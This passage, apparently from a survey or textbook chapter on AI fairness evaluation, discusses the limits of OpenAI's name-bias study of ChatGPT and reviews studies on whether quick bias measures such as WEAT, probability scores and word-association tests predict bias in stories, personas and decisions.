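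Eloundou and colleagues changed only the name on a message, for example by replacing a woman's name with a man's. Her choice of subject, vocabulary and spelling may also suggest who she is, and the chatbot receives these cues in every chat, while it had access to a name in only 15%. The researchers say that their method cannot detect bias that comes from such cues. Hofmann and colleagues' results on African American English suggest that these biases may be serious. Eloundou and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, in which GPT-4 gave less accurate answers to users with less education or weaker English.

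The researchers also filtered out the small share of messages and replies that implied a gender or race or contained a name. This helped hide from the judge which group each reply belonged to. But the filter also excluded users who mention being a mother or an immigrant, whose messages give a chatbot the clearest reason to change its answer, fairly or not.

Names are imperfect stand-ins for groups because they may suggest age, religion or nationality as well as gender and race, and some names suggest much more than others. The lists came largely from US sources, every message was in English, and the study covered two genders and four racial groups. A low score is therefore weak evidence of how a chatbot treats a non-binary user, a pensioner or someone writing in Hindi.

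Testing only first messages misses differences that build up later in a conversation. If a chatbot gives one user a slightly simpler first answer, that user may ask a simpler second question, and the gap between users could widen. OpenAI's release test has more than one turn, but the first is only an exchange of greetings. This limitation matters more as chatbots take on longer work. For example, OpenAI's dots are agents that handle recurring tasks across email, text messages and Slack, so their first reply is a small part of what a user gets from them.

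### A developer marking its own work

Only OpenAI could have run the 2024 study, because only OpenAI had the messages and the unfinished models. Real messages have a considerable advantage over invented prompts. But OpenAI also chose the names, the tasks and the judge, and it decides which results to publish. It could not share the messages for privacy reasons, so nobody outside the company can repeat the study exactly.

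Eloundou and colleagues published the instructions that ChatGPT received along with a user's profile, so that others could run similar tests through OpenAI's API. Outsiders could simulate custom instructions this way, but not Memory. For GPT-4o mini, stereotype rates were about twice as high with Memory as with custom instructions, although the tasks with the highest rates were largely the same. An outside tester might therefore have found only about half the bias that Memory users experienced. The rates may have been lower with custom instructions partly because the published instructions described the profile as irrelevant to 99% of requests and told the model not to acknowledge it unless a request was directly related.

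Raman and colleagues argue that a provider should at least disclose enough for outside researchers to study the fairness of its models. For a chatbot, useful disclosures would include the prompts in the release test, the judge's full instructions and a way to simulate Memory. If the prompts are too private to publish, the developer could let an independent tester run them on the developer's systems. Outsiders can also start from LMSYS and WildChat, the two public collections of chats that Eloundou and colleagues used for their human ratings, although the people in them may not be typical ChatGPT users.

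### When users should get different answers

A chatbot could pass every test in this section by ignoring its users' names, or by not answering at all. Eloundou and colleagues point out that "the chatbot which never responds has zero name bias". They don't want developers to simply switch off Memory and custom instructions, because people use these features to get answers that suit them.

They give arguments for and against using a name to guess a user's gender or race. A chatbot can't make this guess reliably, which is a reason not to act on it, but a guess that is usually right might make the average answer more useful. In their example, a model asked for restaurant recommendations may suggest an Asian restaurant to someone with an Asian-sounding name. Some users might like the suggestion, but the user hasn't asked for Asian food, and someone who gets such suggestions every time may reasonably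 feel that the chatbot has reduced them to their name.

The net score handles part of this well because it counts only differences that the judge rates as harmful. A story with a heroine for a user called Ashley need not count against the model, whereas a test of strict invariance would penalise it. The disadvantage is that the judge's ratings then determine which personalisation is acceptable, and on race they often differ from people's ratings.

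A tester can reduce this dependence by separating what users say about themselves from what a chatbot guesses. One set of prompts would add a relevant fact, such as a pregnancy in a question about medicines, and the answer should change. A second set would change only the user's name in questions where the name is irrelevant, and the quality and substance of the answers should stay the same. As with the two difference-awareness scores, the results should be read together, because a chatbot that ignores all information about its users would pass the second test but fail the first.

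Designing such a test requires knowing which facts about users reach the model. Otherwise, an outsider who finds that users' names have no effect can't tell whether the chatbot treated the users equally or never received their names.

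## Whether the kinds of measure agree

A computer can calculate a WEAT score in seconds, while a hiring audit needs thousands of responses, and a test of stories needs a scorer that people have checked. Testers would save a lot of work if WEAT could replace the slower tests. Researchers examine this by scoring the same models on WEAT and a slower test, then checking whether the models that do badly on one also do badly on the other.

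### What a correlation between measures can show

Most of these studies report Pearson's r, which is 1 if the two sets of scores rise together along a straight line, 0 if they have no linear relationship, and −1 if one falls steadily as the other rises. Some use Kendall's τ (tau), which compares only the order of the models:

τ = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

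If τ is 0.5 and there are no ties, the two measures put 75% of the pairs in the same order. One can also check whether the same model ranks as least biased on both measures, which is often all a buyer wants to know.

A correlation has to be high to be useful for choosing a model. If both sets of scores follow bell curves, two measures with a correlation of 0.5 agree about 67% of the time on which of two randomly chosen models is less biased, compared with 50% by chance. With a correlation of 0.7, they agree about 75% of the time.

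Correlations between measures are very uncertain when only a few models are tested. If the observed correlation is zero, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.88 to 0.88 with five models, from −0.63 to 0.63 with ten, and from −0.45 to 0.45 with 19. Asking each model more questions makes its own scores more precise but doesn't narrow these intervals, and several versions of one model provide less information than the same number of unrelated models. A study of five models can therefore miss a strong relationship or find one that doesn't exist.

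The two measures could correlate perfectly and still disagree on what counts as unbiased. They could rank every model in the same order while one gives a score of zero, meaning no bias, to a model that the other scores as biased.

### Intrinsic and extrinsic bias

Researchers usually ask whether intrinsic bias predicts extrinsic bias, but the meaning of these terms has shifted, as Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) recount in *Bias in Language Models*. When people worked with static embeddings such as word2vec, intrinsic bias was a property of the vectors, and extrinsic bias was a property of a separate program built on them. With BERT and GPT-2, researchers began to count token probabilities as intrinsic too. Later, some defined intrinsic bias as bias measured before fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a task, and extrinsic bias as bias measured after it. By that definition,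 even BBQ measures intrinsic bias if the tester runs it before fine-tuning.

Lum and colleagues also point out that the probability of "he" as the next word equals the share of "he" in a large enough number of samples, although the probability usually counts as intrinsic and the share as extrinsic. Extrinsic tests can also be unrealistic. For example, few users would ask a chatbot whether an unspecified girl or boy is bad at maths. Lum and colleagues would rather sort tests by how closely they match a real use and a harm that could follow from it.

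### Early studies of embeddings and probabilities

The best-known negative result comes from Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*. They trained word2vec and fastText embeddings and measured their bias with WEAT. They then made the embeddings more or less biased, measured them again, and built programs on each version. Some programs detected hate speech in English or Spanish. Others resolved coreference, which means working out who a pronoun refers to, as in "The nurse treated the farmer because she was screaming". They measured bias in these programs as a gap in precision or in the true positive rate.

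Across hundreds of trained models, no relationship between bias in the embeddings and bias in the application held throughout. The clearest was a moderate positive correlation for coreference with word2vec, but there was none with fastText on the same task. In English hate speech detection, the true positive rate gap correlated positively with WEAT when the researchers altered the finished vectors and negatively when they altered the training text, so the pooled data showed no correlation. This design is stronger than a comparison of unrelated models because the researchers changed the bias in the embeddings and could see whether bias in the application changed with it.

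The original researchers expected coreference to show the clearest link, because their coreference test and WEAT both use common career words. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) reanalysed the experiment with WEAT word lists drawn from the application tests. The correlations with coreference bias became moderate to high, but those with bias in hate speech detection stayed close to zero. Even where the correlation was high, an embedding with a WEAT score of zero still had a gap of about 0.1 in F1, a measure of accuracy that combines precision and the true positive rate. A developer could therefore use the adapted WEAT to rank embeddings by coreference bias, but not to show that one is unbiased.

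In *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*, Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022) compared bias measures across 19 models, including versions of BERT and GPT-2. They correlated CEAT, which uses embeddings, and the log-probability score of Kurita and colleagues with bias in toxicity and hate speech detection, and with the toxicity and sentiment of text that the models wrote from BOLD openings. The correlations ranged from −0.58 to 0.73, and few were both positive and significant. StereoSet scores did not correlate significantly with stereotypes in generated text.

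The measures were compared by correlating the variance in each model's scores across groups, which does not show which group did worse. A model could be most hostile to Muslims on one measure and to Christians on another and still have the same variance on both. A high correlation would therefore not have shown that the measures agreed about which groups were at risk.

Their follow-up experiments are more informative. CEAT normally uses pleasant and unpleasant words, while several of the task measures concern toxicity. When Cao and colleagues used toxic and non-toxic words instead, CEAT's correlation with the toxicity measures rose in eight of nine comparisons and stayed the same in the other. The correlation between CEAT and the toxicity of generated text rose from 0.21 to 0.91 for gender bias, but this figure comes from only 12 models because the other seven were unsuited to writing text.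 Many of the new correlations were still not significant. Even so, the overall pattern suggests that part of the original disagreement came from comparing different kinds of bias.

Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2022), in *Debiasing isn't enough!*, did the same for probability-based measures. They took seven BERT-type models and three debiased versions of each, 28 in all, and scored them with StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs and AULA, a variant of All Unmasked Likelihood that gives some words more weight. They also measured gender bias in three tasks: predicting occupations from biographies, judging how similar two sentences are, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The table gives τ before and after fine-tuning:

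| Task | StereoSet | CrowS-Pairs | AULA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting occupations | −0.02, then 0.24 | −0.17, then −0.17 | −0.20, then 0.11 |
| Sentence similarity | 0.53, then 0.38 | −0.08, then 0.12 | 0.24, then 0.13 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.22, then 0.21 | 0.16, then 0.05 | 0.30, then 0.17 |

Only the values 0.53 and 0.30 were significant before fine-tuning, and only 0.38 was significant afterwards. For predicting occupations, the task closest to hiring, all three measures did slightly worse than chance at ordering the models before fine-tuning. The evidence is also weaker than 28 models would suggest, because they are four versions each of seven models.

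The same experiment suggests that the correlations are weak partly because models learn bias during fine-tuning, after the probability scores are taken. Debiasing lowered the scores on all three probability measures but often raised bias in the tasks, because the models learned it again from the task data. In the data for judging whether one sentence follows from another, masculine words were about 2.5 times as common as feminine ones. Labels can also teach a bias, for example if an annotator marks "A woman is walking" as following from "A nurse is walking".

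Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*, found "no tangible evidence" of a link between intrinsic and extrinsic bias. They tested only five models, so they could have missed any link that wasn't very strong. They also found that different embedding measures often gave conflicting results, as did the same measure when the sentence template changed. The small number of models doesn't affect this second finding, because it came from varying the words in a single model. They advise testers to avoid measures based on embeddings and to test fairness in the actual task.

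Agreement can also be misleading. An earlier study found a strong correlation between an intrinsic measure and several task measures, all computed on the same dataset. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) repeated the comparison with the intrinsic measure computed on different sentences, and r² fell to 0.025, so one score accounted for only 2.5% of the variation in the other. The original correlation may have reflected the shared data more than any property of the models that would hold in a new setting.

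### Short tests against stories, personas and exercises

All these studies tested models that people seldom use directly today. Lum and colleagues examined whether the measures agree for chatbots that write long texts. They used seven models from 2023, three sizes of Llama 2 and four of Google's Flan-PaLM. To make sure that any disagreement didn't come from comparing different biases or formulas, they measured only the link between gender and occupation, and applied the same three formulas to short tests and to realistic writing.

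Let p_m and p_f be the shares of texts about a given job that have a male or a female main character, and let p_s and p_a be the shares that match or contradict the job's gender stereotype. Averaging over the jobs gives

neutrality = average of |p_m − p_f|

skew = average of (p_m − p_f)

stereotype = average of (p_s − p_a)

The ideal score for neutrality, skew and stereotype is zero. Suppose a model makes 90% of its engineers men and 90% of its nurses women. Neutrality and stereotype are both 0.8, but skew is zero because the imbalances in the two jobs cancel out. If the model makes every engineer and every nurse a man, neutrality and skew are both 1, but stereotype is zero. Because the formulas can give different results for a model even on the same texts, the researchers only compared scores from the same formula.

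For the short version of neutrality and skew, the researchers gave a model an opening such as "accountant is" and added up the probabilities of male and female next words. For stereotype, they used sentences such as "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients" and asked the model who "he" was. They then replaced "he" with "she" and compared the probabilities of a correct answer. The realistic tasks were to write a bedtime story about a child who grows up to do a certain job, a persona of someone with that job who uses a software product, and a short paragraph about such a person for someone learning English. The models wrote 30 or 64 texts for each of 40 jobs, and the researchers classified each text by its pronouns.

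The 13-billion-parameter Llama model, the middle of three sizes, was the least biased on all three short tests. In the realistic tasks, it was the least biased on neutrality only in the English exercises, on skew only in the bedtime stories, and on stereotype in none. The short tests therefore matched the realistic tasks in two of nine comparisons, while picking one of the three models at random would match in three on average. The Flan-PaLM models showed a similar pattern.

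Two correct picks out of nine is consistent with chance. If the nine comparisons were independent, a short test that picked the right model half the time would get two or fewer right in about 9% of such experiments. The result doesn't prove that the short tests are worthless, but it does rule out a short test that nearly always picks the right model, which is what a buyer would need.

The realistic tasks also disagreed with one another, so a developer who tests bedtime stories can't assume the result applies to personas. Random sampling explains little of this disagreement, at least for skew, whose standard error is at most about 0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1 with 40 jobs and 30 texts for each. Neutrality is less reliable because it uses absolute values, which turn every chance deviation into apparent bias. With 30 texts per job, even a perfectly balanced model would score about 0.15.

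But each task had only one prompt. A second wording of the request for a bedtime story might also have changed the ranking, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the task from the effect of the wording. Lum and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't base their wording on a systematic review of real requests.

These results come from models several generations old, and newer models may behave differently. But the more recent models in *StereoTales* showed a similar gap between their BBQ scores and the stories they wrote.

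### Tests that start from prompts

Fairness measures can agree weakly even when they all score generated text. In *Why Don't Prompt-Based Fairness Metrics Correlate?*, Zayed, Mordido and colleagues (2024) gave ten open models the prompts from BOLD, HolisticBias and HONEST, and measured how far the toxicity of the responses differed between groups. The correlation across metrics was 0.30 for gender bias and 0.18 for religious bias.

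They suggest six reasons for the low agreement: the grammar, wording and source of the prompts, how provocative they are, how each test turns text into a score, and which groups it covers. BOLD's gender prompts, for example, are about American actors and actresses, while HolisticBias also covers transgender and non-binary people.

Their remedy, CAIRO, has three language models each write five paraphrases of the original prompts. It then scores the ten models with different combinations of these 15 paraphrases, always including the originals, and keeps the combinations for which the metrics agree best. The correlations rise to 0.90 for gender and 0.98 for religion.

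These figures don't show that the tests measure the same thing. If each of two tests can use any seven of the 15 paraphrases, there are about 41 million pairs of combinations. Many overlap, so they aren't independent, but searching that many pairs with only ten models will tend to produce high correlations even between unrelated measures. The reported p-values, 0.0009 and 0.00006, would be meaningful only if the researchers had chosen the combinations in advance.

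Two of the study's other results also suggest that the high correlations come mostly from selection. First, the average correlation over all combinations did not rise with their size in the way it should if the tests measured a common bias hidden by random effects of wording. Averaging over more paraphrases should reveal such a bias. Second, selection changed which models looked worst. Only two of the five models ranked as most biased by religion before selection were still in the top five afterwards, compared with an average of 2.5 for two unrelated rankings of ten models.

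Zayed and colleagues chose the combinations of paraphrases and reported the correlations on the same ten models. A fair test would choose the paraphrases on one set of models and calculate the correlation on another. If the correlation stayed near 0.9, the selected prompts would probably measure something real. Zayed and colleagues accept that measures that agree may still share the wrong proxy for bias. They also found that the correlation rises when the tests cover the same groups, which doesn't depend on how they chose the paraphrases and fits what Cao and colleagues found.

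### From associations to decisions

The main evidence that a quick test can predict behaviour comes from a method borrowed from psychology. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) adapted the Implicit Association Test into a prompt. The model receives a list of words such as "home", "wedding" and "management", and writes either "Julia" or "Ben" after each one. Outsiders can run this test on a closed model. The researchers found strong stereotypes in models that appear unbiased on standard benchmarks.

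The preprint relates the word-association scores to embedding-based measures and to decisions. Jessica (2024), who discusses it on a statistics blog in *What to make of implicit biases in LLM output?*, reports that the associations predicted models' decisions in related tasks. For instance, a model that pairs women with the home and men with the office would tend to make decisions along the same lines.

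This is better evidence than a correlation between two sets of test sentences, but two features of the design make agreement more likely. The decisions concern the same stereotypes as the word lists, and the model compares people instead of assessing one person on their merits. If two fictitious people differ only in their names, the model has little else on which to base its decision. Bai's result therefore supports using word associations to predict comparisons of this kind, but an employer who scores detailed applications one at a time needs separate evidence.

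A newer study, Abdullah X's *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026), tests something closer to that employer's case and finds almost no connection. It used Chilean surnames, some of which are associated with the upper class. Given only a surname, eight recent models first divided 100 points between possible answers about the prestige of the person's university and the type of school they had attended. The models then scored 192 invented profiles for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid. Each profile appeared once with an elite surname and once with a common one.

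| Model | Extra points for high status with an elite surname | Change in decision score, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 62.1 | 0.000 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 53.6 | 0.002 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 41.8 | −0.002 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 40.8 | −0.049 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 36.9 | 0.031 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0 | −0.021 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7.0 | 0.095 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 6.0 | −0.034 |

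The associations weren't just a response to unusual names, because elite surnames also got more points than rare surnames without particular status. But they had almost no effect on the decisions. For five models, Abdullah X ruled out an effect of more than 0.10 standard deviations in either direction. Judging Gemini 3.6 Flash by its associations would have raised a false alarm about this kind of decision. Llama 4 Maverick had one of the weakest associations and the largest effect, though even that was small.

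The correlation between association and decision was 0.201 across the eight models, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.59 to 0.79, so Abdullah X says only that the study found no reliable link. The sign of the correlation also depends on the units. It is positive in raw score points, but the models used very different scoring scales, and the standardised effects in the table give a correlation of about −0.19. The individual effects are stronger evidence than the correlation, because nearly all the decision effects are close to zero and leave little variation for any measure to predict.

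The decision task may also have limited how much bias could appear. Each profile contained four kinds of relevant evidence, and the main prompts specified how to weigh them. When the prompts omitted the weights, differences between elite and common surnames were still not significant after correction for the number of tests. The study used invented profiles in one language, and it did not include the planned repeat runs or English version because spending had passed a $6.75 limit.

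Bai and Abdullah X can both be right, because a stereotype may affect a decision more when the model has little other evidence. BBQ's ambiguous and disambiguated questions differ in a similar way. Someone could test this explanation directly by giving the same models the same names in both kinds of task and gradually adding relevant facts.

A test of associations will also miss any bias that an agent learns after the test, while it works. *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that models can form new social biases as they explore.

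### Noise, mismatch or no common bias

One possible reason for disagreement is noise. A measure that gives different results when the tester changes the prompts can't agree well with any other measure, even if both concern exactly the same bias. Statisticians describe the effect as

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

A measure's reliability here is the correlation between its scores for the same models on two equivalent sets of prompts. If two measures of the same bias have reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, they will correlate at only about 0.55. Low reliability is a plausible part of the explanation for weak agreement between measures, given the sensitivity to templates, prompts and decoding settings described in earlier sections. A tester can check reliability by splitting the prompts into two random halves and comparing the models'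 scores on each. If the halves disagree, the remedy is to use more prompts, paraphrases and samples.

The measures may also disagree because they concern different harms or groups, which can happen even if both are perfectly reliable. Cao's change of word lists and the reanalysis of Goldfarb-Tarrant's experiment both support this explanation. It implies that a tester should choose a measure that covers the same harm, groups and kind of text as the intended use. But the more closely a quick test matches one use, the less useful it is as a general substitute. For example, a word list taken from a coreference test may predict bias in coreference but not in hate speech detection.

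A model may also have no single underlying bias to measure. It could avoid stereotypes in job applications, where developers have trained it to be careful, and repeat them in bedtime stories. GPT-4's associations with African Americans similarly differed depending on whether the prompt named the group or used its dialect. If this explanation is right, better prompts and scorers will not make the measures agree, an average over several measures has no clear meaning, and testers have to measure each use separately.

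The best evidence for this last explanation is that Lum's realistic tasks disagreed even though they used the same models, groups, formulas and kind of stereotype. This evidence isn't conclusive, because each task had only one wording. The three explanations can also apply together. Mismatch seems to explain much of the weak correlation in the early studies, but it can't easily explain why stories and personas about the same jobs gave different rankings.

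Two things can be causally related even when their correlation is low. Bias in reasoning was only modestly correlated with bias in answers on BBQ, but Rajwal and colleagues found that adding unbiased reasoning to the prompt made the answers less biased in all five models. Studying reasoning or internal associations may therefore help a developer change a model's behaviour, even if they are poor predictors of which model will behave best.

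Someone who still wants to use a quick score as a substitute should first validate it for the intended use. Detecting a true correlation of 0.7 four times out of five takes about 14 independent models, and detecting one of 0.5 takes about 29. A buyer with three candidate models can't do this, and would learn more by testing all three on the real task. That may not cost much when the answers are short: Abdullah X collected 8,256 responses, including all the decisions, for about $3. Realistic tests of long texts cost more, mainly because people have to check the scorer. For those, a quick test can help decide which groups and stereotypes to examine first, as long as none are dropped because of a low score.
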